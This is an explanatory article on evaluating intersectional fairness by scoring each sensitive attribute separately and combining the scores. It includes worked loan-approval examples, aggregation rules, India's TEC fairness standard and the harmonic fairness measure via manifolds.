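# Divide-and-conquer evaluation of intersectional fairness: scoring each sensitive attribute separately and combining the results

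## What it means to check fairness one attribute at a time

Divide-and-conquer evaluation of intersectional fairness checks a decision system for unequal treatment when several personal characteristics are of concern at once. The evaluator scores the system separately for each characteristic, such as sex, race or age, and then combines the scores into a single number. The system may be a machine-learning model that approves loans or ranks job applicants, a written rule, or a human panel. The method needs only the decisions and some facts about the people who received them.

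An auditor typically has a file with one row per person, containing the model's decision and several attributes such as sex, race and age group. Most fairness measures, however, handle only one attribute. Bian and You (2025) tabulated twenty existing measures in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*. By their definitions, fourteen of these, including nearly all the familiar ones, apply to a single attribute, most often one with only two values. Three allow several attributes. An auditor can still use a single-attribute measure by repeating the check for each attribute in turn. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) mention this option in *Fair Enough?* but warn that it can miss disparities between, say, Black women and white men.

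### Attributes and groups

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age group, for which unequal treatment is a concern. Many of these attributes are set out in law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The UK Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including disability and pregnancy.

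An evaluator must decide what values an attribute can take before scoring it. Regoli and colleagues use age to show that this choice can change the result. An evaluator could treat each year of age as a group, or could use bands of under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60. Applicants under 30 may do as well overall as applicants over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. The evaluator also needs data on the attribute, so an employer that never asked applicants about their religion cannot score fairness by religion.

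A *single-attribute group* is everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women. A *combined group*, which many papers call an intersectional group, is everyone who shares a value on each of several attributes, such as Black women.

The word "intersectional" comes from legal scholarship. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, objected to a "single-axis framework" that she found in US antidiscrimination law, feminist theory and antiracist politics. People thought about sex discrimination with white women in mind and about race discrimination with the more privileged Black people in mind, so they overlooked Black women in both cases. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars coming from any direction, and sometimes from all of them, can cause an accident. She argued that Black women can experience discrimination much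 as white women do, much as Black men do, or as the combined effects of both, and that they sometimes experience it specifically as Black women, in a form that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

Crenshaw wrote about people's lives and legal claims, and a table of approval rates captures only a little of that. The nearest statistical counterpart to her last case is an *interaction*, the part of a combined group's outcome that the separate effects of its attributes don't explain. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) applied her idea to machine learning in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. They describe each person by the full set of sensitive values, for example gender, race and nationality together, and require that the probability of getting a loan be similar for every such set. They also want protection for women as a whole, so they see the combined groups as a supplement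 to the single-attribute groups.

### The two rates

To compare groups, the evaluator has to choose a rate. The *favourable-decision rate* is the share of a group that receives the decision people want, which in lending is approval. *Demographic parity* requires this rate to be the same for every group. The *true-positive rate* is the share calculated only among people who merit the favourable decision, which in lending means those who would repay. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the requirement that true-positive rates be the same across groups *equal opportunity*.

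Write D = 1 for approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and A for the sensitive attribute. Then:

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A = a) is the same for every value a.
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every value a.

Hardt and colleagues stated the two conditions for an attribute with two values; the versions here cover any number. They preferred equal opportunity to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender could meet demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, when groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment.

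Foulds and colleagues generally disagree, and calculation can't settle the dispute. They argue that differences in measured merit or risk often result from racism, poverty and other structural disadvantage, so a criterion that takes those differences as given can build the disadvantage into decisions. They therefore consider equal outcomes between groups usually desirable, with exceptions such as applicants' own choice of university department.

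The approval rate can be calculated from the lender's decisions alone. The true-positive rate also depends on whether applicants would have repaid, which a lender seldom learns about those it rejects, so it often has to rest on an estimate or on a sample with known outcomes. The two rates can lead to different conclusions about the same model, so an evaluator comparing single-attribute groups with combined groups should use the same rate for both.

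### Separate scoring and the super-attribute

With a rate in hand, the evaluator can set up the comparison in two ways.

In *separate scoring*, the evaluator splits the applicants by sex, computes the rate for men and for women, and turns the difference into a score. The evaluator then regroups all the applicants by race and does the same. Finally, the evaluator combines the per-attribute scores into one *aggregate score*, such as their maximum or mean. *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (Bian, Luo and Xu, 2024) uses this method, computing a distance between groups for each attribute and then taking either the largest distance or the average.

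The alternative is to merge the attributes before scoring. A *super-attribute* is one artificial attribute with a value for every combination of the original attributes' values. Sex and race, with two values each, become a single attribute with four values. Any measure that accepts an attribute with many values will then work. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses such an attribute, with the values Black men, white men, Black women and white women, and measures disparity as the highest group value minus the lowest.

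Applying that subtraction to a chosen rate across the groups defined by one attribute gives the *per-attribute gap*, and applying it across the combined groups gives the *intersectional gap*.

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) calls fairness under separate scoring "independent group fairness" and fairness across all combinations "intersectional group fairness". *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) uses the same terms. "Independent" here means only that the evaluator considers each attribute on its own, not that sex and race are statistically independent. Statistical independence is a separate matter that becomes important later.

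Yang and colleagues explain that the number of groups is the sum of the attributes' value counts when attributes are scored separately, and the product when they are merged into a super-attribute. If one attribute has two values and another has six, separate scoring has 8 groups and the super-attribute has 12. Adding a third attribute with three values raises the totals to 11 and 36. Bian and You use these same sizes to show how quickly a merged attribute grows. With ten two-valued attributes, the totals are 20 and 1,024.

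For two attributes with two values each, separate scoring and the super-attribute both happen to have four groups, which makes them look more alike than they are. Under separate scoring, the groups are men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, and each person belongs to two of them. Under the super-attribute, each person belongs to exactly one group.

*Generalizing Fair Top-$k$ Selection* (2026), on choosing the best $k$ candidates from a ranking, takes a mixed approach. It puts all sensitive values into one composite attribute but lets a candidate hold several of them. "Female" and "Black" remain separate values, and the evaluator can add an artificial value, "Black Female", where that combination matters.

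### Why "divide and conquer"

The name comes from a passing remark by Bian and You, who were worried about computing time. They suggested that a measure able to handle several attributes directly would break a large problem into smaller ones, "akin to the divide-and-conquer strategy" of computer science.

"Divide and conquer" has a fairly strict meaning in computing. An algorithm splits a problem into parts of the same kind, solves each part, and combines the answers into the answer to the original problem. Merge sort is the standard example. It cuts a list of numbers in half, sorts each half, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The result is always correctly sorted because each number is in exactly one half and the merging step uses all the numbers.

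Scoring fairness by sex and then by race uses the same applicants in both splits, so the parts overlap. More importantly, once the evaluator has reduced the data to one rate for women and one for men, it is no longer possible to tell which women were Black. A combining rule can recover that information only under special conditions. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) shows that its per-attribute terms give the exact intersectional value if the attributes are statistically independent in the population and remain independent among people who receive the same decision.

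Without some such condition, an aggregate score is valid only for the attributes taken one at a time. The maximum of the per-attribute gaps, for example, is the largest gap on any one attribute, but it may be far from the largest gap between combined groups.

### A running example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan. There are 250 applicants in each of four combined groups: white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Three different models have each processed all the applications, with these approval rates:

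| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The figures are invented and rounded to two decimals. Equal group sizes simplify the arithmetic and make sex and race independent among the applicants, since half of the men and half of the women are Black.

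In Model 1, women's approval rate is 0.15 below men's among both white and Black applicants, and Black applicants' rate is 0.20 below white applicants' among both men and women. Sex and race therefore do not interact when the gaps are measured as differences in approval rates. In Model 2, white women are approved far more often than white men, but Black women are approved far less often than Black men. In Model 3, Black women's approval rate is less than half that of the other three groups, whose rates are nearly equal.

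Every single-attribute rate is an average of rates in this table. For women under Model 1, the two relevant cells are white women at 0.55 and Black women at 0.35, with 250 applicants in each:

(250 × 0.55 + 250 × 0.35) / 500 = 0.45

So the model approves 45% of women. In general, each cell counts in proportion to its share of the larger group:

P(approved | woman) = P(white | woman) × P(approved | white woman) + P(Black | woman) × P(approved | Black woman)

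This is the law of total probability. If every combined group had the same approval rate, every single-attribute group would have that rate too. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes the same point for any number of attributes. Equal rates across single-attribute groups don't guarantee equal rates across combined groups, because quite different pairs of combined-group rates can have the same average.

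The approval rate for women depends on each cell's share of the women who applied, as well as on the approval rate in each cell. If the 500 women were 400 white women and 100 Black women, and Model 1 kept the same approval rate in each cell, the rate for women would be 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.51 instead of 0.45, although neither group had become more likely to get a loan. A single-attribute rate can therefore differ between two lenders, or between two years at the same lender, solely because the mix of applicants differs. The true-positive rate for women is also a weighted average, but its weights are each cell's share of the women who would repay, which can differ from its share of all women who applied.

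## Scoring each attribute and combining the scores

An evaluator has to make several choices to turn the approval rates of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants into a pass-or-fail verdict. The evaluator should make these choices before seeing any scores, because each one can change a fail to a pass.

### The procedure

In *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) proposed a twelve-step procedure for certifying AI systems as fair. The auditor checks one attribute at a time because they considered it difficult to test all the attributes combined. The procedure also covers the training data and periodic recertification, so the core of an evaluation by separate scoring takes fewer steps.

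1. Fix the attributes and the values of each. Badly placed cut points can hide a disparity, as with the broad age bands described earlier. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, searched for the cut points in skin tone that make the groups' outcomes differ most, with each group counted in proportion to its size. These groups showed finer patterns of disparity than predefined skin-tone categories did. An evaluator who borrows the idea should choose the cut points on one part of the data and score the system on another, since a search for the largest difference will turn one up even in random data.

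2. Choose the metric. This takes extra care when the system can make more than two decisions. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, trained a model to sort people in the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, into three classes of income and education. The largest gap between men and women in the share assigned to any one class was 0.32. When they looked only at whether the model put a person in the low-income, low-education class, the gap was 0.05.

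3. Score each attribute and estimate the uncertainty. In the running example, Model 1 has a sex gap of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.21. Its race gap is 0.625 − 0.425 = 0.20, with an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.26. Chance could easily account for the difference between the two gaps, so a report shouldn't present race as clearly the larger problem. For metrics with no simple error formula, the evaluator can use the bootstrap: draw applicants at random from the file, with replacement, until the new file is as long as the old one, recompute the scores, and repeat this many times to see how much they vary. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, built such intervals into an Indian audit tool. Drawing whole rows keeps each person's sex and race together, so the same draws also give an interval for the aggregate score.

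4. Combine the per-attribute scores into one aggregate score.

5. Compare the result with a pass mark. Real systems almost never reach a gap of exactly zero, so practitioners commonly pick a largest tolerable disparity, as Grazioso and colleagues note. Agarwal and colleagues used a tolerance of 10% and suggested a narrower one where bias is less acceptable. A gap of 0.08 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.14 neither clearly passes nor clearly fails a mark of 0.10, and the evaluator should decide beforehand what to do in such a case.

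6. Report the per-attribute scores beside the aggregate, along with each group's rate and size. *APFEx* (2025), a paper on intersectional fairness, gives the largest gap for each attribute separately and puts the intersectional gap next to them.

### Attributes with more than two values

When an attribute has two groups, the gap is the difference between their rates. Race, religion and age usually have more than two values, so the evaluator has to reduce several rates to one number for each attribute before combining the scores. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that there are several natural ways to do this, which all agree when there are only two groups.

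Suppose a lender has 250 applicants in each of four age bands. It approves 60% of those under 30, 60% of those aged 30 to 44, 70% of those aged 45 to 59, and 30% of those aged 60 and over. The evaluator assumes the 30 to 44 band is privileged. Write $r_j$ for the approval rate of group $j$, $r_{-j}$ for the rate among everyone else, and $k$ for the number of groups, with the privileged group as number 1. Bian and You list four ways to extend demographic parity to an attribute with several groups. The last formula below, the largest pairwise difference, appears in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Duong and Conrad, 2024).

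- Privileged group against everyone else, merged: $\lvert r_{-1} - r_1 \rvert$. The result is 0.07.
- Average distance from the privileged group: the mean of $\lvert r_j - r_1 \rvert$ over the other groups. The result is 0.13.
- Each group against the rest, averaged: $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \lvert r_{-j} - r_j \rvert$. The result is 0.17.
- Average pairwise difference: $\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert r_i - r_j \rvert$. The result is 0.20.
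- Largest pairwise difference: $\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j$. The result is 0.40.

Bian and You's printed formula for the average pairwise difference multiplies by the number of pairs where it should divide, so anyone who codes it from their paper needs to correct it.

The same decisions produce scores from 0.07 to 0.40, so whether they meet a pass mark of 0.10 depends on the scoring method. The lowest score comes from merging the other groups before comparing them with the supposedly privileged band. Applicants aged 45 to 59 do better than that band and applicants over 60 do much worse, so their differences offset each other in the merged rate of 0.53. Measuring each group's distance from the privileged band before averaging prevents this. The two methods would agree if every other group did worse than the privileged one and the average weighted each group by its size.

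Comparing everyone else with a privileged group suits an attribute for which history clearly shows who has been favoured. The result depends heavily on which group the evaluator names as privileged. If the evaluator had chosen the band from 45 to 59, the merged comparison would have given 0.20 instead of 0.07. Agarwal and colleagues concede that someone could manipulate the choice of privileged and unprivileged classes to get a favourable result. Merging also hides differences among the other groups. For example, an audit that compares white applicants with all others can't show that a lender treats Asian applicants well and Black applicants badly.

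Comparing each group with the rest needs no assumption about who is privileged. Its main use is in locating a problem, so the evaluator should keep the separate results as well as their average. Here they show the oldest band 0.33 below the rest, while neither band under 45 differs from the rest by more than 0.07. A close relative, which *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024) lists among its building blocks for bias measures, compares each group with the whole population. This always gives a smaller figure, because the group is part of what it is compared with. If the group makes up a share $w$ of the applicants and the overall rate is $r$, then

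$$r_j - r = (1 - w)(r_j - r_{-j}).$$

The rate for the oldest band, a quarter of the applicants, is therefore 0.25 below the overall rate. For a group that makes up 80% of applicants, the difference from the overall rate would be only a fifth of the difference from the other applicants' rate.

The average pairwise difference counts every pair equally, so it understates the disadvantage of a single badly treated group. If a lender approved nine groups at the same rate and a tenth at a rate 0.40 lower, only 9 of the 45 pairs would differ, and the average would be 0.08.

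The largest pairwise difference avoids this dilution. Duong and Conrad report that Žliobaitė, a researcher on discrimination measures, recommends it after discussions with legal experts. Grazioso and colleagues justify it with John Rawls's principle of justice, under which a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group. The principle supports the measure only loosely, because the difference can shrink without that group being treated any better. The lender in the example could cut the difference from 0.40 to 0.30 by refusing more people aged 45 to 59, without approving any more applicants over 60. Reporting the lowest rate alongside the difference would show this.

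An attribute with more values tends to have a larger maximum difference between groups. When an evaluator merges two groups, the merged rate lies between the two original rates, so merging can reduce the largest difference but never increase it. If the age bands were only "under 45" and "45 and over", the rates would be 0.60 and 0.50, and the largest difference would be 0.10 instead of 0.40. Random variation also tends to produce a larger maximum difference when there are more groups. If a lender decided 1,000 applications by coin toss, the expected largest difference would be about 0.025 between two equal groups and about 0.10 among six. The average pairwise difference doesn't have to grow, because splitting a group into two parts that the lender treats alike adds a pair with no difference.

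When an audit reports the largest gap across several attributes, that gap will often come from the attribute with the most values. It may reflect a real disparity that finer groups reveal. But two lenders' race gaps aren't comparable if one auditor used two racial groups and the other used six.

### Measures for several attributes

Once each attribute has a score, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. Duong and Conrad put this choice in a wider classification of discrimination measures, organised by how many attributes there are and how many groups each has:

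| Attributes | Groups | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One | None recorded | Not measurable, except through proxy variables |
| One | One | Zero, or the distance from a 100% rate, or the distance from an expected rate |
| One | Two | Absolute difference |
| One | More than two | Pairwise differences, combined by a maximum or sum |
| Several | Combined groups | Differences between the combined groups in the data, combined in the same way |
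| Several | Single-attribute groups | A score for each attribute, then a combination of those scores |

Data contain only one group for an attribute more often than it might seem. If every applicant is male, an evaluator can't compare men with women. Duong and Conrad allow a score of zero in this case, but in a combined score that zero would look like evidence of equal treatment. It is safer to mark the attribute as unmeasured and leave it out of the total.

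Duong and Conrad write separate scoring as two nested operations, which they call aggregators:

$$\psi = \operatorname{agg}^{(2)}_{\text{attributes}} \Big\{ \operatorname{agg}^{(1)}_{\text{pairs of groups}} \lvert r_i - r_j \rvert \Big\}$$

The inner operation reduces the results for one attribute's groups to a score, and the outer operation combines the scores across attributes. The two operations can differ, so an evaluator might take the largest difference within each attribute and then the mean across attributes. If evaluators write only "we used the maximum", readers can't tell whether they used it within attributes, across attributes, or both.

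They recommend separate scoring when there are very many combined groups, or when the evaluator doesn't consider intersectional discrimination important. The second condition is a large concession, because separate scoring can miss intersectional discrimination entirely. In their example of four people, an old man and a young woman get the favourable outcome, while an old woman and a young man don't. The separate scores combine to 0, but the score across combined groups is 1.

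### Rules for combining

Bian and You give formulas for two outer rules, the maximum and the mean. The sum, the weighted mean and a requirement that every attribute pass are also simple to apply. For the three lenders' models, the per-attribute gaps combine as follows:

| | Sex gap | Race gap | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
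| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Model 2 scores zero under every rule, because its opposite treatment of white and Black women cancels out before the combining starts.

The maximum equals the worst per-attribute gap. A developer can't lower it by adding attributes on which the model does well, which makes it the safest of these rules for people who face one severe disparity. But it depends on a single attribute, so Models 1 and 3 both score 0.20 although Model 3 has the larger sex gap. Reducing Model 3's sex gap from 0.20 to 0.15 would not improve its score. The rule also favours many moderate gaps over one slightly larger gap, so gaps of 0.19 on each of five attributes score better than a gap of 0.20 on one attribute and none on the other four.

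The mean falls when the gap on any attribute shrinks, and it differs between Models 1 and 3. However, small gaps offset large ones, so a model with gaps of 0.35 and 0 has the same mean as Model 1. *FairMT* (2025) makes this objection to sums and averages for models that perform several prediction tasks at once. The mean also falls if the evaluator adds an attribute on which the model has no gap. Adding a third attribute of this kind lowers Model 1's mean from 0.175 to 0.117 without changing any decision. This benefits developers who can choose the list of attributes, at the expense of the people disadvantaged by the largest gap.

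*HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, uses a mean of this kind for a task on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It calculates how much a model's performance varies between groups defined by state, by gender and by age, and averages the three figures. It then rescales the result against those of the other models in the test. A model whose disparity equals the average for all the models gets a score of 0.5, however large that disparity is. Adding another model to the comparison can also change its score.

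The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of attributes, so it ranks systems in the same order whenever the attributes are the same. Unlike the mean, it never falls when the evaluator adds an attribute, but small gaps can add up to a large score. A lender with a gap of 0.05 on each of eight attributes scores 0.40, the same as Model 3. The sum therefore favours systems that have been examined less closely, and it gives developers who expect to be scored this way a reason to keep the list of attributes short. It also has no fixed upper limit, so a pass mark set for two attributes can't be used for eight.

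A weighted mean lets the evaluator count some attributes more than others. If sex has a weight of 0.7 and race 0.3, Model 1 scores 0.165. With the weights reversed it scores 0.185, so with a pass mark of 0.17 the verdict would depend on the weights alone. Unequal weights can have good reasons, such as better data on one attribute or a longer record of discrimination on another, but they need a written justification, and the report should also show the result under equal weights. Weighting by the number of people affected makes the treatment of small minorities nearly irrelevant to the total, even though it looks neutral.

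Under the rule that every attribute must pass, the evaluator compares each gap with a pass mark and fails the system if any gap exceeds it. This is the same as applying one mark to the maximum gap, unless the marks differ between attributes. With marks of 0.15 for sex and 0.25 for race, Model 1 passes and Model 3 fails, although their maximum gaps are equal. The procedure of Agarwal and colleagues allows different marks, since the auditor defines a tolerance band for each attribute. A pass or fail verdict doesn't show how close the system came to the mark, so a model with a gap just under the mark on every attribute gets the same verdict as one with no gaps. Each extra attribute also adds a chance of failing through random variation.

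The right rule depends on the purpose. For a pass-or-fail decision, separate marks for each attribute are the easiest to defend, because a good result on race can't offset a bad one on sex. The mean is more useful for noticing any change in one system over time, with a fixed list of attributes.

### What the sum measures

In the table above, the sums for Models 1 and 3 are 0.35 and 0.40. These are also the differences between the approval rates of white men and Black women: 0.70 − 0.35 and 0.70 − 0.30. This is no coincidence. Write WM, WW, BM and BW for the approval rates of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. When the four groups are of equal size,

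men − women = (WM + BM)/2 − (WW + BW)/2

white − Black = (WM + WW)/2 − (BM + BW)/2

Adding the two lines gives

(2 × WM − 2 × BW)/2 = WM − BW.

The rates of white women and Black men cancel. The result holds whether or not sex and race interact, so it holds for Model 3, where nearly all the disadvantage falls on Black women. It also holds for Model 2, where white men and Black women both have a rate of 0.20 and the sum is correctly zero. However, that sum does not reflect the large differences between other groups in Model 2, such as white women and white men.

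The identity requires signed gaps, meaning the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. Suppose a lender reversed Model 1's treatment of the sexes, so that the rates were 0.55 for white men, 0.70 for white women, 0.35 for Black men and 0.50 for Black women. The signed gaps would be −0.15 for sex and 0.20 for race, and their sum, 0.05, would again equal the difference between white men and Black women. An evaluator who dropped the minus sign would get 0.35, which is the difference between white women and Black men. With equal groups, the sum of the absolute gaps always equals the larger of these two differences.

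The identity fails when group sizes are unequal. If Model 1's four approval rates stay the same but the applicants are 250 white men, 400 white women, 250 Black men and 100 Black women, the sex gap falls to 0.09 and the race gap to 0.15. Their sum is 0.24, although white men's approval rate still exceeds Black women's by 0.35. The sum can also be too large. With 400 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 400 Black women, the gaps are 0.27 and 0.29 and the sum is 0.56, far more than the difference between any two of the combined groups. Most of the men are now white and most of the women Black, so each gap includes part of the other and the sum counts it twice. For the true-positive rate, the number of applicants who would repay has to be equal across the four groups.

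With more than two attributes, the sum can also differ from the real gap between groups, even when the groups are the same size. For example, if disability is a third two-valued attribute, and the lender approves 70% of applicants in each of seven of the eight combined groups but 30% of disabled Black women, each per-attribute gap is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The sum is 0.30, but the real difference is 0.40. With three attributes, the sum is sure to match the difference between the most and least advantaged groups only if the attributes don't interact. An evaluator can therefore read the sum as a difference between real groups only when there are two attributes with two values each and the four groups are about the same size.

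### India's fairness rating standard

At least one official scheme combines per-attribute scores into a single rating. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a body under India's Department of Telecommunications, issued a draft standard on the fairness of AI systems, TEC 57050:2022, on 29 December 2022 (nasscom, 2023). *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes the resulting standard. An auditor assesses the risk of bias with a questionnaire, chooses metrics and thresholds, and then tests the system. The standard includes a *Bias Index* for each protected attribute and one *Fairness Score* for the whole system. Both come from the 2022 paper by Agarwal, who works at TEC, and colleagues.

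The 2022 paper defines the Bias Index of attribute $i$ as

$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij} - M'_j\right)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of metrics, $M_{ij}$ is the value of metric $j$ for attribute $i$, and $M'_j$ is the ideal value of that metric, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. For $m$ attributes, the Fairness Score is

$$FS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} BI_i^2}.$$

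A perfectly fair system has an index of 0 on every attribute and a score of 1. Agarwal and colleagues call a system unbiased on an attribute if its index is at most 0.1, and fair overall if its score is at least 0.9.

The method combines the indexes by taking their root mean square, which is the square root of the average of their squares. Squaring gives large values extra weight, so the result lies between the mean and the maximum. With the difference in approval rates as the only metric, Model 1 gets a Fairness Score of 0.82 and Model 3 gets 0.80. Model 2, which approves 80% of white women and 20% of Black women, gets a perfect 1.00.

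Agarwal and colleagues tested the scheme on the Adult dataset, where the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000. They reduced each attribute to two values, comparing white people with everyone else and married people with everyone else. Two of their five metrics were the difference and the ratio between the two groups' rates of high income in the training data. The other three measured the errors and successes of a model trained on that data. They then resampled the data to even out the favourable outcomes for one attribute at a time, and repeated the test.

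| Version of the data | Index for race | Index for sex | Index for marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Balanced by race | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Balanced by sex | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by marital status | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Balancing by race removed most of the measured racial bias, but the Fairness Score rose only from 0.646 to 0.651 because marital status had by far the largest index and dominated the total. Anyone who saw only the Fairness Score would miss the reduction in racial bias.

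A system can also pass overall while failing on one attribute. In the version balanced by marital status, the index for race is above the limit of 0.1, and the Fairness Score is just below the 0.9 needed to pass. If the auditor added a fourth attribute with an index of 0.06, the score would rise to 0.901 and the system would pass, even though its index for race had not changed. With m attributes, one index can reach 0.1 × √m before the system fails overall, if the others are zero. For four attributes that is 0.2, twice the limit for a single attribute. The published procedure offers some protection, because the auditor has to check every metric against its tolerance band before calculating the totals.

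Mixing differences and ratios in one index also distorts the result. In a dataset of health-insurance customers, the rates of the favourable outcome for men and women differed by only 0.03, but both rates were low, so their ratio was 0.75. The three metrics for the model's predictions were all within 0.012 of their ideal values. The ratio accounted for about 98% of the squared total, which raised the index for gender to 0.112 and lowered the Fairness Score to 0.888. The system therefore missed both pass marks, although Agarwal and colleagues concluded that this dataset showed no significant gender bias.

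Their procedure lets the auditor skip the two training-data metrics if the developer won't share the training data, as long as the certificate mentions the omission. The health-insurance model's Fairness Score would be 0.991 if calculated from the other three metrics alone. A developer could therefore turn a narrow fail into a comfortable pass by withholding data. Fixing the list of metrics in advance, and refusing to compare scores based on different lists, would prevent this.

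Other work has adopted the formulas with changes. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) keeps the same pass marks but prints the Fairness Score as a sum over metrics instead of attributes. Prakash and colleagues, whose Nishpaksh tool implements the TEC standard, define $M'_j$ as the metric's value for a "baseline fair model" instead of its ideal value. In their test on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, they trained the baseline under a demographic-parity constraint, but it still had a gap of 0.19 in favourable-outcome rates. The model they trained with race-sensitive features and no constraint had a gap of 0.11. Under their definition, a system with the same gap as the baseline would get an index of zero on that metric, while a system with no gap would get a nonzero index.

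## A published measure built this way: harmonic fairness via manifolds

Bian and colleagues' *harmonic fairness measure via manifolds* (HFM), proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, also scores each sensitive attribute separately. It uses distances between people's records, whereas the Indian standard uses rates, such as the share of women approved. HFM compares how far apart the groups are under a model's decisions with how far apart they already were under the true outcomes in the data. It is one of the three measures in Bian and You's table that allow several sensitive attributes.

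The idea comes from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. The evaluator treats each person as a point whose coordinates are the person's non-sensitive features, such as income and debt, and the outcome. If a woman and a man have nearly the same finances, their points are close together when both get a loan and further apart when only he does. A manifold is a curved space on which each group's points are assumed to lie, but the calculation uses only the points.

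### Calculating the score

For a person $p$, write $x_p$ for the non-sensitive features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $y_p$ for the outcome. For each attribute $i$, the evaluator finds the nearest person $q$ who has a different value of that attribute:

$$\delta_i(p) = \min_{q:\,a_i(q)\neq a_i(p)} \sqrt{\lVert x_p - x_q\rVert^2 + (y_p - y_q)^2}$$

The evaluator then takes either the maximum or the average over all $n$ people, and combines the $m$ attributes in the same way:

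$$D^{\max} = \max_i \max_p \delta_i(p), \qquad D^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \delta_i(p)$$

The evaluator does all this once with the true labels, which gives $D$, and once with the model's predictions in place of $y$, which gives $D_f$. The score is

$$\text{HFM} = \log\left(\frac{D_f}{D}\right).$$

The score is positive when the predictions separate the groups more than the labels do, and negative when they separate them less. The formula is written without a base for the logarithm, but the published results fit base 10. An earlier version for a single binary attribute, in *Measuring Model-Induced Discrimination via Efficient Fairness Approximation* (Bian and Luo, 2024), uses $D_f/D - 1$ instead.

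Suppose a lender has four applicants and records only their income, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Applicant | Income | Would repay | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| White woman | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Black man | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Black woman | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The Black man's nearest white applicant is the white woman, whose income differs from his by 0.1. Both would repay, so with true labels their distance is 0.10. The model approves her and rejects him, which raises the distance to √(0.1² + 1²) = 1.00. The full set of nearest distances is:

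| Applicant | Sex, labels | Sex, predictions | Race, labels | Race, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| White woman | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Black man | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Black woman | 1.04 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.03 |
| Maximum | 1.04 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

In the average version, the mean distance over the two attributes is 0.378 for the labels and 0.641 for the predictions, so the score is log(0.641/0.378) = 0.23, which means the groups are further apart in the predictions than in the labels. In the maximum version, both distances are 1.08 and the score is 0, even though the model approves only white applicants and rejects a Black man who would have repaid. The Black woman is the furthest from the white applicants in both the labels and the predictions, so her distance alone determines the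 score.

The measure combines the attributes before dividing. In the example, the average version gives −0.16 for sex alone and 0.42 for race alone, and the combined score of 0.23 is neither the larger of these nor their mean. A combined score always lies between the lowest and highest per-attribute scores, so it can hide the worst attribute even in the maximum version. In Bian and colleagues' results, the combined maximum score matches one attribute's score to four decimal places on three of the four datasets with two attributes.

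### A faster approximation

Finding every nearest neighbour directly means comparing each person with everyone outside their group, so the work grows with the square of the number of people. Bian and colleagues offer an approximation, which handles one attribute as follows:

1. Multiply the outcome and each feature by random weights and add up the results. This projects every person onto a random line, with one number per person.
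2. Sort people by that number.
3. For each person, go along the sorted list in both directions and calculate the true distance to at most $m_2$ people from other groups on each side. Keep the smallest.
4. Take the maximum and the average of these distances over all people.
5. Repeat with a second line at right angles to the first, then repeat the whole process $m_1$ times with new lines. Keep the smallest maximum and the smallest average.

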